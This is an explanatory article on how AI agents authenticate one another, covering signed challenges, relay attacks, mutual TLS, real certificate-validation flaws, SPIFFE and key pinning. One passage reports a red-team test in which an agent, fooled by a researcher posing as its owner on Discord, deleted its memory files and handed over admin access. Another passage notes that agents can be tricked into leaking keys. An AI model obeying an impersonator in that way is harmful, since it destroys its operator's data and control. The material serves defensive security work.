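# Mutual authentication between AI agents, and defences against false identities in agent networks

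## What does it take for one AI agent to know which agent it is talking to?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that acts through tools and messages on behalf of a person or organisation, called its operator. Agents with different operators now deal with one another directly, handing over tasks, buying services and making payments, often with no person following the exchange. In mutual authentication, each party proves its identity to the other before either sends anything that matters. Most of the techniques come from ordinary network security and are decades old. These techniques are harder to apply to agents because software is easy to copy and the other agent's operator may be a stranger.

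Practice is well behind the available techniques. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents identities of their own. Another 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call a service. A service that receives a shared key cannot tell which agent sent it.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a hospital's agent that files a patient's claim with an insurance company's agent. The hospital's agent sends the treatment details, and the insurer's agent checks the coverage. An outsider who passes as the hospital can claim for treatment that nobody received. South and colleagues also point out that an insurer's agent with no means of checking may turn down genuine claims because they might be false. An outsider who passes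 as the insurer receives the diagnoses and treatment records that the hospital sends, and can reply with false approvals or refusals. Encrypting the connection does not solve the problem, because the encrypted connection may be to an impostor.

A name is weak evidence of identity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a test in which a researcher on the chat platform Discord changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel they had already been using, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed, and rejected the false identity. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. This time it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Several researchers had failed to pass as the owner before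 one succeeded, so the test shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. The false identity here was a person's, but an agent that reads another agent's description of itself has no better evidence. Giving the agent its owner's user number would have helped on Discord, but agents that work across many platforms often have no such fixed number.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The usual remedy is a key pair, two mathematically related values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature for any message, a string that matches only that message. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and a match means that the signer held the private key. Nobody has a feasible way to work out the private key from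 the public one.

Two agents could share a secret password instead, but this scales badly. Giving every pair of n agents its own secret takes n(n − 1)/2 secrets (van Oorschot, 2021, *Computer Security and the Internet*). For 1,000 agents, that is 499,500 secrets, compared with 1,000 key pairs.

A public key is only a number, though, and the insurer's agent still has to learn whose it is. It can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), a body whose signature on such statements others have agreed to accept. The insurer's agent checks the signature with the CA's public key, which it must already hold. Certificates are one option among several. *Entity Authentication Using Public Key Cryptography* (1997), a federal standard from the US standards agency NIST, also allows a security officer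 to check an entity's credentials and enter its name and key in a secure database. Either way, later authentication depends on matching the key to the right party. If the CA certifies the wrong party under the hospital's name, that party's signatures will all verify as the hospital's.

The hospital's agent has to show that it can use the private key that matches its certificate. The certificate alone is not proof of identity, because certificates are public and anyone who has dealt with the hospital may have a copy.

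### The signed challenge

Suppose the hospital's agent simply signed the words "I am the hospital". Anyone who recorded the message could send it again next week, which is a replay attack. The cure is to make the agent sign something that did not exist until a moment ago. The 1997 standard does this in three messages, here with the hospital's agent making contact:

1. The insurer's agent sends a fresh random number, R₁.
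2. The hospital's agent picks its own random number, R₂. It signs the string (R₂, R₁, "insurer") and sends the signature, R₂ and its certificate.
3. The insurer's agent checks the certificate, the signature, and that the signed string contains the R₁ it has just sent. It then signs (R₁, R₂, "hospital") and sends that signature with its own certificate.

The hospital's agent runs the same checks on the third message, which completes the exchange. If the numbers are 128 bits long and an attacker has recorded a million earlier exchanges, the chance that the next challenge matches a recorded one is about 3 in 10³³.

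According to NIST, the signer adds a random number of its own to the signed string because otherwise the other side would choose everything that gets signed. Without that number, a dishonest insurer could send the digest of a payment order as its "random" challenge and get back a signed payment order.

The standard makes the intended recipient's name optional, but leaving it out is risky. Suppose the hospital's agent contacts a dishonest pharmacy on ordinary business. The pharmacy opens a connection to the insurer, poses as the hospital, receives R₁ and passes it to the hospital's agent as its own challenge. The hospital's agent signs (R₂, R₁), the pharmacy forwards the signature, and the insurer's agent accepts the pharmacy as the hospital. If the signed string included the recipient's name, it would name the pharmacy, and the insurer's agent would reject it.

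### Relaying the proof

Names do not help against an attacker on the line between two parties that intend to talk to each other. The attacker forwards all three messages unchanged, so the signatures are genuine, the numbers are fresh, the names are right, and both checks succeed. But the traffic still runs through the attacker, and the exchange does not protect later messages. The attacker can let the claim through and change the account number for the payment. NIST lists session capture and the modification of transmissions among the threats that its protocols do not address.

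Van Oorschot compares a relay attack to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters by post, black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are really playing each other, but each thinks the novice is the opponent. Asking for a harder proof of identity doesn't help, because the party in the middle can pass on that request too.

Encryption does not solve this problem either if the parties set it up separately from the identity check. Two strangers typically agree on an encryption key using the Diffie–Hellman method. Both use a public prime p and a public base g. Each picks a secret exponent, raises g to that power, and sends the other the remainder after dividing by p. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret exponent and takes the remainder again, which gives both the same result.

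Van Oorschot sets an exercise with p = 11 and g = 2, values far too small for real use. The hospital's agent picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The insurer's agent picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16, and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. The hospital's agent then computes 5³ = 125, and the insurer's agent computes 8⁴ = 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so their shared key is 4. With a prime hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both transmitted numbers cannot find the key.

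An attacker who can replace messages does not need to find it. The attacker chooses secret exponents 6 and 7, sends the insurer's agent a 9 instead of the 8, and sends the hospital's agent a 7 instead of the 5.

| | Secret exponent | Number sent | Number received | Resulting key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Insurer's agent | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The attacker can compute both keys, so it decrypts each message from one side, reads or alters it, and re-encrypts it for the other. If the two agents run the signed challenge over these connections, the attacker relays that too, and both agents wrongly conclude that they have a private connection to each other.

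The agents can prevent this attack by signing the key agreement itself. In the Station-to-Station protocol, from *Authentication and authenticated key exchanges* (Diffie, Van Oorschot and Wiener, 1992), each side signs the number it sent together with the number it received. The insurer's agent would sign the pair (5, 9), but the hospital's agent received 7 and sent 8, so it expects the insurer's signature on (7, 8). The attacker cannot produce that signature without the insurer's private key, so the hospital's agent ends the exchange. Each side also encrypts its signature under the new key, which is evidence that the signer holds that key.

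A program sometimes has to prove its identity over an encrypted connection that other software has already opened. *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels* (Williams, 2007) describes a general method for doing this, called channel binding. Each end derives an identifier from the connection, and the identity check confirms that the two identifiers match. If a third party sits between the two ends, each end has a separate connection to it, so the identifiers differ and the check fails. Williams also requires that the program send nothing confidential until the check is complete.

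*Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025) describes a working attack on eBay's open-source login server for FIDO UAF, a standard under which a user's device signs a challenge in place of a password. The server had FIDO's certification but did not enforce channel binding. An attacker could therefore log in as an honest user by relaying messages through a malicious server, without access to the user's device. The eBay server also failed to inspect the challenge data inside the signed response, but the attack needs only the missing binding.

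Van Oorschot advises using one integrated, standard protocol for both jobs, because attempts to combine separate ones tend to fail. The usual choice is TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, currently specified in Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026).

### Identity, permission and trust

After the insurer's agent confirms that it is connected to the hospital, it still has to decide whether to pay. South and colleagues separate authentication, which confirms an entity's identity, from authorisation, which determines what that identity may do. In their example of an authorisation failure, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process, and the agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone.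 No one was impersonated, but the credentials carried no information about the agent's limits.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that a service can also establish an agent's authority to do something without learning who granted that authority, much as a theatre admits whoever holds a ticket.

Authentication and permission don't establish trust, the expectation that the other party will behave well. A clinic that pads its bills can hold a valid certificate and full permission to file claims. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about identity documents. For a party to rely on an AI system's ID, the ID must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author and belong to the system that presents it. Cryptography can help with all three, but the party must also trust the author, which requires other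 evidence.

### What the identity attaches to

"The hospital's agent" could mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (a model with its instructions and tools), the workload (one running process on one machine) and the delegated authority that a person or organisation has granted. The hospital and the insurer may well rent the same model from the same company, in which case the model's identity does not distinguish their agents. A certificate in the hospital's name identifies the operator, so the insurer knows whom to pay or sue, but it may cover hundreds of running processes.

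Chan and colleagues attach IDs at an even finer level, to instances, which are roughly single chat sessions with one user. They do so because an attacker may hijack one session while the others carry on normally, and an investigator will want to know which one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes combining several of these in one record: the agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope of its task and the period of validity.

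Standards bodies have not settled the question. NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and plans a demonstration project. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, a working group has adopted a draft that began as Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). Flanagan reports that participants at a recent IETF meeting were still discussing how the identity of a piece of software differs from the identity of one running copy.

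The distinction matters in practice because agents can be copied. A signature check uses only a public key, a message and a signature, so its result does not depend on which machine did the signing. If an operator or a thief duplicates an agent together with its private key, both copies pass. Otsuka and colleagues note that cryptography cannot distinguish between copies of container images (packaged programs ready to run), model files or API keys. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an agent's directory copied to two servers. Both copies carry the same identifier, and without a further rule giving authority to one of them, they cannot both safely act as the same continuing agent.

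Two copies of the hospital's agent might file the same claim with the insurer twice. Otsuka and colleagues warn that where agents vote or rate one another, hundreds of simultaneous copies could use one credential and inflate the count. A network can stop the simplest form of this attack by refusing a second vote from the same key. Binding the key to a protected area of a processor makes copying harder, though Otsuka and colleagues judge that an attacker can still replicate such areas across machines. A successful exchange therefore establishes only that something able to use the private key is at the other end of the connection now.

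### Closed and open networks

How far an agent can rely on another agent's identity depends on who issued it. In a closed network, an administrator issues the identities. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for this, checks properties of a running program before issuing it a credential, such as the user account it runs under and the fingerprint of its container image. A rogue program on the same machine therefore cannot get another program's credential simply by asking for it. The administrator also has a list of the credentials it has issued, can withdraw any of them, and knows which department to contact about each one. A hospital group can run its own agents this way, and can include an insurer's agents if each organisation agrees to accept the other's certificate authority.

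An open network has no such administrator. Any operator can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and use the public key, or an identifier linked to it, as the agent's name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) bases agent identity on decentralised identifiers of this kind. They prevent impersonation, because nobody without an agent's private key can sign as that agent, and they let an agent recognise a key it has dealt with before. But they don't show who is behind a key or how many other keys the same operator holds. One operator can therefore carry out a Sybil attack, entering the network as thousands of seemingly separate agents, each of which authenticates correctly, and using them to gain influence or rewards meant for many parties.

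## How does mutual TLS prove identity at both ends of a connection?

TLS combines the signed challenge and the key agreement in one opening exchange, the handshake. The side that opens the connection is the client and the other side is the server, so an agent may be the client in one call and the server in the next. On an ordinary website, only the server proves its identity in the handshake, and the visitor logs in afterwards with a password. Under mutual TLS (mTLS), the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

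### The handshake

Suppose the hospital's agent calls the insurer's agent. Under Rescorla's standard, the main messages are:

1. **ClientHello.** The hospital's agent sends a fresh random number and a Diffie–Hellman number, its key share. It also lists the signature methods it accepts and usually names the server it wants to reach.
2. **ServerHello.** The insurer's agent replies with its own random number and key share. Both sides can now compute shared keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
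3. **CertificateRequest.** After a short message of settings, the insurer's agent asks for a client certificate. It can list the CAs it accepts. Without this request the connection is ordinary one-sided TLS.
4. **The server's proof.** The insurer's agent sends its certificate, a signature called CertificateVerify, and a Finished message.
5. **The client's proof.** The hospital's agent checks these, then sends its own certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished message.

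Each signature covers a hash of the transcript, which is every handshake message so far, in order. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The Finished message is a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the right secret key can compute. Its key comes from the shared keys, so it shows that the signer also holds them.

| Sender | Message | What it covers |
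|---|---|---|
| Insurer's agent | CertificateVerify | Both random numbers, both key shares, the certificate request and the insurer's certificate |
| Insurer's agent | Finished | All of the above and the insurer's signature |
| Hospital's agent | CertificateVerify | All of the above, the insurer's Finished message and the hospital's certificate |
| Hospital's agent | Finished | All of the above and the hospital's signature |

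The signed string consists of 64 spaces, a label, a zero byte and the transcript hash, for a total of 130 bytes with the common SHA-256 hash. The label is different for clients and servers, so nobody can take a signature that an agent made as a server and present it as a client's. The spaces block an attack on earlier versions of TLS, in which an attacker could choose the first 32 bytes of a message and get it signed.

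### Why relaying fails

Like the Station-to-Station protocol, TLS stops an attacker who replaces the key shares, because each side's signature covers the shares it sent and received. If the attacker forwards the original shares instead, the signatures match, but the attacker does not know the shared keys and so cannot read the traffic or change it unnoticed.

The dishonest pharmacy fails too, because the hospital's signature covers the pharmacy's certificate, which serves the same purpose as the recipient's name in the earlier exchange. A CA's mistake also does less harm than it would with one-sided TLS. An attacker with a wrongly issued certificate in the insurer's name can fool the hospital's agent and collect the patient records it sends, but can't log in to the real insurer as the hospital.

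Someone who steals the hospital's private key can pose as the hospital, but cannot use that key to pose as the insurer to the hospital. They also cannot decrypt recorded sessions, as long as both sides used fresh key shares and erased the secrets afterwards.

Rescorla warns that self-signed certificates without a useful name may allow a misbinding attack, which matters in open networks because agents there often generate their own keys. The attacker registers another agent's public key as its own, and a third party then attributes the real key holder's messages to the attacker. An optional TLS extension reduces this risk by adding a hash of the parties' external identities to the handshake.

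The server can send data before the client has proved its identity, so the insurer's agent should hold back confidential material until it has checked the hospital's Finished message. The client cannot tell from the handshake whether the server accepted its certificate. If the hospital's agent needs to know, the application protocol has to include a confirmation.

### What each side has to check

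The handshake proves that the other side holds the private key for a certificate. Each agent must decide separately whether to trust that certificate, and Rescorla leaves the detailed procedure to other standards. This decision involves five checks.

| Check | What the agent confirms | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each certificate has a valid signature from the one above it, up to a root CA the agent already accepts, and every issuer had permission to issue certificates | Anyone can make a certificate in the hospital's name |
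| Dates | The certificate has started and has not expired | A key that leaked years ago still works |
| Name | The certificate names the right party | Any other customer of the same CA can pass as the hospital |
| Permitted use | The certificate allows client authentication for the caller, or server authentication for the side that answers | A certificate for another purpose, such as running a website, gives access to the claims system |
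| Revocation | The CA has not withdrawn the certificate | A thief can use a stolen key until the certificate expires |

Checking the name is harder for the server than for the client. The client's TLS software can compare the server's certificate with the name the client is connecting to. The server may not have a particular client name to compare, so its TLS software can verify the certificate chain, but the application has to read the name and match it to an account. GitHub's *mTLS* (2023) gives a minimal setup for a Java server that accepts any client certificate from a CA it trusts, even one issued for another purpose. That may be enough if a private CA issues certificates only to programs that should have access, but with a public CA, the server would also admit programs that should not.

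### Errors in real systems

Keycloak, a popular open-source login server, could read the client's name from the wrong certificate. Along with its own certificate, a client may need to send those of the CAs above it. Java's TLS library passes the whole list to the application but verifies only the first certificate as the client's. GitHub's researcher found that Keycloak searched the list for any certificate with the requested client's name and trusted the match. An attacker could therefore put its own valid certificate first, add a homemade one in another client's name, and act as that client. It did not need a private key for the homemade certificate. Keycloak's developers fixed the flaw by making the server read only the first certificate.

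Checking whether a certificate has been revoked can also create vulnerabilities. Apereo CAS, another login server, could look up revoked certificates in a directory that required a password. It took the directory's address from the certificate it was checking but sent the password from its own settings. The researcher made a certificate that pointed to a machine he controlled and received the password. In Bouncy Castle, a cryptography library, text in a certificate's name field could change the database query the library used to find other certificates. The query ran before the signature check, so the attacker did not need a genuine certificate. GitHub recommends checking revocation only after all other checks have passed, and never relying on an address that the certificate supplies.

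A server can also request a client certificate without requiring one. If the client sends an empty certificate message, or one with an unacceptable chain, the TLS standard lets the server continue and treat the client as unauthenticated. Keylime, an open-source tool that checks whether remote machines are running unaltered software, mistakenly used this setting. Its registrar made client certificates optional from version 7.12.0, so any client could connect, according to a February 2026 advisory in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

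Software that deliberately uses the optional mode has to check the TLS library's verification result afterwards to see whether the certificate was valid. Mbed TLS's *Limited authentication bypass in TLS 1.3 optional client authentication* (2024) explains that some versions of that library could wrongly report a certificate issued for another use as valid for client authentication.

Session resumption, which saves time when two programs reconnect, creates a further problem. After a full handshake, the server can give the client a ticket tied to a shared secret, and the client can present the ticket instead of a certificate and signature for up to seven days. The server then relies on the identity it checked earlier. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, describes such a failure in *Resolving a Mutual TLS session resumption vulnerability*. Its software did not recheck the client's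 certificate on resumption, and a mistake in separating customers' sessions let clients resume sessions where they should not have been able to.

Resumption also allows a client to send data in its first message, before the server has contributed anything new to the connection, so an attacker can record that message and send it again. Rescorla gives a duplicated money transfer as an example and forbids clients from sending anything this way that is unsafe to repeat. An agent that makes payments should therefore leave the feature off.

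These cases don't show how common such errors are, because researchers report the flaws they find and say little about systems that work. GCVE's *Improper Certificate Validation*, a public database page, linked 2,373 vulnerabilities to faulty certificate checks as of mid-2026. That count covers all uses of certificates, including one-sided TLS.

### How organisations configure mutual TLS

The largest measurement of mTLS use, *Mutual TLS in Practice* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), recorded traffic at the edge of an American university's network for 23 months, up to March 2024. The data included 1.2 billion mTLS connections, with about 2.2 million different server certificates and 3.4 million client certificates. The share of TLS connections that used mTLS rose from 1.99% to 3.61%. A medical centre accounted for nearly two-thirds of incoming mTLS connections, so the data is a better guide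 to hospitals than to other settings. Little of this traffic can have come from AI agents communicating with one another.

In about 13.4 million of the connections, both ends presented the same certificate. Both therefore held the same private key, so each could pose as the other. A dialysis machine maker's service had 4,403 clients in such connections over 700 days. The researchers also saw servers accept client certificates that had expired more than 1,000 days earlier.

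In 45.71% of connections to outside servers with certificates from a public CA, the client certificate came from a private source and had no issuing organisation filled in. Dong and colleagues therefore question how carefully servers check their clients. The blank field is weak evidence by itself, since a server that holds the right CA key can still verify the certificate properly. Certificates with the placeholder names that software fills in by default, such as "Internet Widgits Pty Ltd", are more worrying, and every connection that used one succeeded.

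TLS 1.3 encrypts certificates, so the study has no data on those sent in TLS 1.3 connections, which made up 40.86% of all TLS traffic. Older versions send certificates unencrypted, and more than 60,000 of the client certificates in the study contained personal names or user accounts. TLS 1.3 would also hide an agent's identity from anyone watching the network, which is a good reason to require it.

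### How agents obtain certificates

An operator with thousands of agents cannot issue certificates by hand. SPIFFE, the framework for closed networks described earlier, automates the work. Its names look like web addresses. The hospital's claims agent might be spiffe://hospital.example/claims, where "hospital.example" is the trust domain, the set of programs whose identities one administrator controls. SPIRE, the main open-source implementation, runs a central server that acts as a private CA, and a helper program on each machine. The agent gets its certificate as follows:

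1. The helper proves to the central server which machine it is on, for example with a signed document from the cloud provider or a key in a security chip.
2. The claims agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It needs no password.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and collects the facts about it that SPIFFE checks. This step is workload attestation.
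4. If the facts match an entry that the administrator has registered, the helper generates a key pair and the central server signs a certificate with the agent's SPIFFE name.
5. The helper gives the agent the certificate, the private key and the root certificates it should accept. It repeats the process well before the certificate expires, by default about halfway through its life.

This means nobody has to store a first secret for each new agent in a file or a container image. However, attestation checks the program and its surroundings, not the instructions the agent has taken in since it started. An agent that a malicious document has turned against its operator still matches its entry and gets a certificate.

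When the hospital and the insurer agree to accept each other's CAs, SPIFFE requires each to use the other's root certificate only to verify names in the other's trust domain. The insurer's CA therefore cannot issue an identity that the hospital's agents would accept as belonging to the hospital.

### Cutting off a compromised agent

SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default. Short lifetimes are an alternative to revocation lists, the signed files in which a CA publishes the serial numbers of certificates it has withdrawn.

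Revocation lists only work if every other agent fetches them. If an agent can't reach the list, it must either accept the certificate, which lets an attacker use a revoked certificate by blocking the download, or refuse it, which means a fault at the CA can stop connections across the network. TLS 1.3 reduces this problem by letting a server ask the client for a recent statement, signed by the CA, that the client's certificate is still valid. Revocation lists also identify certificates by serial number, so each certificate from an issuer needs a unique one. Dong and colleagues found 38,965 client certificates from one issuer, the file-transfer service Globus, that all had the serial number 00, so a list could not revoke one without revoking the rest. Globus's certificates lasted only 14 days, which limits the harm.

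When certificates have short lifetimes, an administrator can revoke an agent's access by no longer renewing its certificate. If agents renew one-hour certificates at the halfway point, a certificate has between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. If a CA instead publishes a revocation list once a day, a revocation takes 12 hours on average to reach agents, even if they download each new list immediately. A 90-day certificate renewed at the halfway point would have more than two months left on average, so certificates that long do need revocation. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* applies the same reasoning to public certificates. The free CA's "shortlived" certificates, which last about six days, contain no revocation information.

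Frequent renewal makes agents more dependent on the CA. A thousand agents that each renew every 30 minutes need 48,000 certificates a day, or one every 1.8 seconds. That is a light load for a computer, but if the CA fails, the first agents lose the ability to prove their identity after half an hour, and the last lose it after an hour.

Short certificate lifetimes work best against a thief who has copied a key to another machine, because the copied key stops working when its certificate expires, even if nobody notices the theft. They help much less against an attacker who controls the running agent, because the helper keeps renewing the agent's certificate until someone removes the agent's entry.

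A connection can also outlast the certificate used to open it. TLS does not check the certificate again while a connection stays open, and a resumption ticket can last seven days even if the certificate lasts only an hour. A server can extend the original login indefinitely by issuing new tickets. Rescorla recommends limiting the total time based on the certificate's lifetime and the chance of revocation. Rosomakho and Reddy (2026) have drafted an extension that would let each side present a new certificate during an open connection. Until TLS software supports something similar, an operator that relies on one-hour certificates should close connections and expire tickets within the hour.

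### Client certificates from public CAs

A private CA suits agents that share one operator. Until recently, agents from different organisations could use a public CA, which browsers and operating systems trust by default. Many public certificates allowed both server and client authentication, so a company could also use its website's certificate to identify its software to a partner. That option is closing because of a rule for browsers.

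Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for CAs that want Chrome to trust them. Google wants these CAs' hierarchies to be used only to identify servers. Intermediate CAs, which issue certificates on behalf of a root, must be limited to server authentication if their owners disclosed them on or after 15 June 2026. The same applies to every ordinary certificate issued on or after 15 March 2027. A CA that breaks the rule loses Chrome's trust for new certificates 90 days after Google detects the violation.

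CAs have set different dates for ending client authentication in public certificates. Let's Encrypt planned to drop it from its default certificates on 11 February 2026. Its *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025, updated March 2026) gave existing users of a special client profile until 8 July 2026. DigiCert may include client authentication until 1 March 2027, according to its *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*. Public certificates can now last at most 200 days, so the last ones that support client authentication should expire by the end of September 2027.

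This affects few certificates overall. In Dong and colleagues' data, public CAs had issued only 22,677 of the 3.4 million client certificates used in mTLS, or 0.7%. But where outside clients connected to servers run by the university's local partner organisations, 96.62% of clients used a certificate from a public CA. The researchers also found 1,611 certificates that servers used in some connections and clients used in others. Let's Encrypt had issued about half of them.

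For agents, the result is lopsided. The insurer's agent can still use a public certificate to prove its identity when it answers a call, but the hospital's agent will have no such certificate for making one. The operators have several ways round this:

- They can exchange the roots of their private CAs, as SPIFFE allows. If 100 organisations each did this with every other, they would need 4,950 separate arrangements.
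- They can join a shared CA outside the browsers' system, which takes only 100 enrolments. DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) recommends the X9 PKI for this and reports that the Chrome team also called it a good alternative. DigiCert sells certificates from X9, so its recommendation is not disinterested.
- The answering agent can accept server-only certificates from callers by switching off the permitted-use check. The certificate still names the right organisation, but anyone who steals the key to the hospital's website can then file claims as the hospital.
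- Each agent can record the other's key in advance, a practice known as pinning.

Google's policy does not cover private CAs or CAs outside Chrome's list. A company that runs a public CA can therefore sell client certificates from a separate root, but each receiving organisation must choose to accept that root.

Chrome also intends to stop trusting public CAs whose own keys use P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key, on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts about a quarter of the web's unexpired certificates under such CAs. The change can affect agents even though they don't need Chrome to connect to each other, because the CAs will be moving customers to new issuing certificates. An agent with a fixed list of acceptable issuers may reject a genuine partner unless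 its operator updates the list.

### API keys and bearer tokens

Most services that agents use today require an API key or a bearer token, a string that a login server issues, often for a limited time and purpose. Either one works for anyone who presents it. The agent must send the secret itself with its requests, so the service receives it, and any log or proxy along the way may too. If the hospital's agent sends its token to a false insurer, that insurer can use it at the real one.

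With mTLS, the private key never crosses the network. A dishonest server receives only a signature that is valid for one handshake, so a copy of it in a log is useless. The server needs to store only the root certificates of the CAs it accepts, rather than a secret for each client. It also checks the certificate once per connection, whereas it would have to check a token with each request.

This protection ends if someone copies the private key, which then works from any machine until the certificate expires or the CA revokes it. An attacker can trick a language-model agent into repeating an API key that is in its instructions. A private key normally stays with the TLS software, outside the text that the model reads, but an agent with permission to open files may be able to find the key and send it. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents this. An attacker who has taken over the agent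 could still make calls through it, but could not copy the key for use elsewhere.

Tokens can specify what the holder may do, such as file claims but not read payment histories, whereas a certificate usually gives only a name. Tokens also pass through proxies that end the TLS connection. An operator can combine the two by having the login server write a hash of the agent's certificate into the token. The service then accepts the token only over an mTLS connection that uses the same certificate, so a stolen token is useless without the private key. But the hash changes with the certificate, so an agent that gets a new certificate every half hour needs new tokens just as often.

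## What does pinning a certificate or key add, and what does it cost?

An agent that accepts public CAs normally lets each of them certify any name. Even if the hospital buys all its certificates from one CA, the insurer's agent will accept a certificate in the hospital's name from any other CA on its list. An attacker needs only one of these CAs to make a mistake or suffer a break-in. Bortzmeyer (2015), in *RFC 7469*, says that break-ins at two CAs, Comodo and DigiNotar, made people aware of the weakness. A third CA, TURKTRUST, mistakenly issued a certificate that allowed its holder to certify others.

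Pinning limits which credentials an agent accepts from one particular peer. The insurer's agent records the hospital's certificate, public key or CA, and from then on rejects any caller that claims to be the hospital but doesn't match the record.

### What to pin

A pin is usually a hash. A hash of the whole certificate changes with every renewal, because the serial number and dates change. A public-key pin covers only the key and a label for its algorithm. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) uses this form so that a website can get a new certificate for an old key without breaking the pin. An agent can also pin a CA's key and accept any certificate that CA issues for the expected name. The CA may be a public one or a private one that the peer runs.

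Suppose the hospital's agent has a certificate for a key, K₁. In June the hospital renews the certificate and keeps K₁. In December it renews again from the same CA, but with a new key, K₂.

| What the insurer's agent pinned | June: same key | December: new key | Who can still pose as the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original certificate | Fails | Fails | A thief who has K₁'s private key |
| Public key K₁ | Passes | Fails | A thief who has K₁'s private key |
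| A public CA's key | Passes | Passes | A thief who has the current private key, or anyone who gets a false certificate from that CA |
| The hospital's private CA's key | Passes | Passes | A thief who has the current private key, or anyone who gets a false certificate from the hospital's own CA |

If the hospital moved to a different CA but kept K₁, the key pin would pass and the CA pin would fail. A CA pin can also fail when the CA replaces its own issuing certificate, as many public CAs are about to do.

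Pinning a private CA is usually the best choice for organisations that have a contract with each other. It protects them from mistakes by public CAs and lets each side replace its agents' keys as often as it likes. SPIRE generates a new key with every certificate, so a pin on one agent's key would fail after about half an hour.

When checking a pin, the agent has to hash only the certificates that form the verified chain and ignore any extras, as Evans and colleagues require. Otherwise an attacker could match the pin by sending a copy of the hospital's real certificate, which is public, along with its own. Keycloak made the same kind of error with client names.

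An agent can also accept a pinned key with no CA behind it. But then no CA can revoke the key, so if a thief copies it, the hospital has to ask every partner to delete the pin.

### Where the first pin comes from

The safest way to get a pin is through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. For example, the hospital and the insurer could write their pins into the contract between them. This takes work for every pair of organisations. If 100 organisations each run 100 agents and pin one another's agents individually, each organisation has to record 9,900 keys, or 990,000 in total. If they pin private CAs instead, each records 99 keys, or 9,900 in total.

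Trust on first use avoids this work. The agent accepts whatever key its peer presents at first contact, records it, and requires the same key from then on. This protects later connections if the first was not intercepted. An attacker who intercepts the first contact can present its own key to both agents, and each will record it as the other's. The attacker can then read and change everything the two agents send, and both will accept its key again next time.

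To stay hidden, the attacker has to intercept every later connection too. If it misses one, the hospital presents its real key and the insurer's agent rejects the hospital as an impostor. A failed pin check therefore shows that the key has changed, but not which key was false.

On the web, an attacker at first contact also needs a certificate that the browser accepts, which Evans and colleagues count as a partial safeguard. Agents that accept self-generated keys lack this safeguard and may also make far more first contacts than a browser does. If an insurer starts 1,000 short-lived copies of its agent and each begins with no stored pins, an attacker has 1,000 chances. A shared store of pins reduces this to one.

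An agent's name can also serve as its pin. *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, defines an agent's identifier as a hash of its public key. The software hashes the key with SHA-256, hashes the result with RIPEMD-160, and writes the final 160 bits as 32 letters and digits. A prefix indicates the key's algorithm and size.

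Anyone who has such a self-certifying identifier can hash the key the agent presents and check that the hash matches the identifier. An impostor would need a different key with the same hash, which would take about 10⁴⁸ attempts to find. First contact is then safe, provided the identifier came from a reliable source. If the insurer's agent copies the identifier from a forged directory entry, the attacker's key will match it.

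Like any self-generated key, the identifier lets an agent recognise a peer it has dealt with before, but does not show who operates that peer. Duda and colleagues therefore base trust on the company that provides the agent. In one version of their design, the agent's record sits under that company's domain name, and DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain records, protects it. The insurer's agent then depends on the domain name system to learn who operates the other agent.

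The computer scientist Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn conjectured that no naming system could be readable, secure and free of central control at once. Some later systems combine the three by recording names on a blockchain. Even in those systems, a registration shows only who claimed the name "hospital", and the claimant may not be the hospital.

### HTTP public key pinning

Google built the keys of its own websites into its Chrome browser. These pins helped to expose the DigiNotar attack in 2011 and the TURKTRUST certificate in 2012, according to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017). But Google could not add every website to the browser by hand. HTTP public key pinning (HPKP), the 2015 standard by Evans and colleagues, let sites set their own pins:

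1. The site sends a list of key hashes with its pages, and a period for which the browser should remember them.
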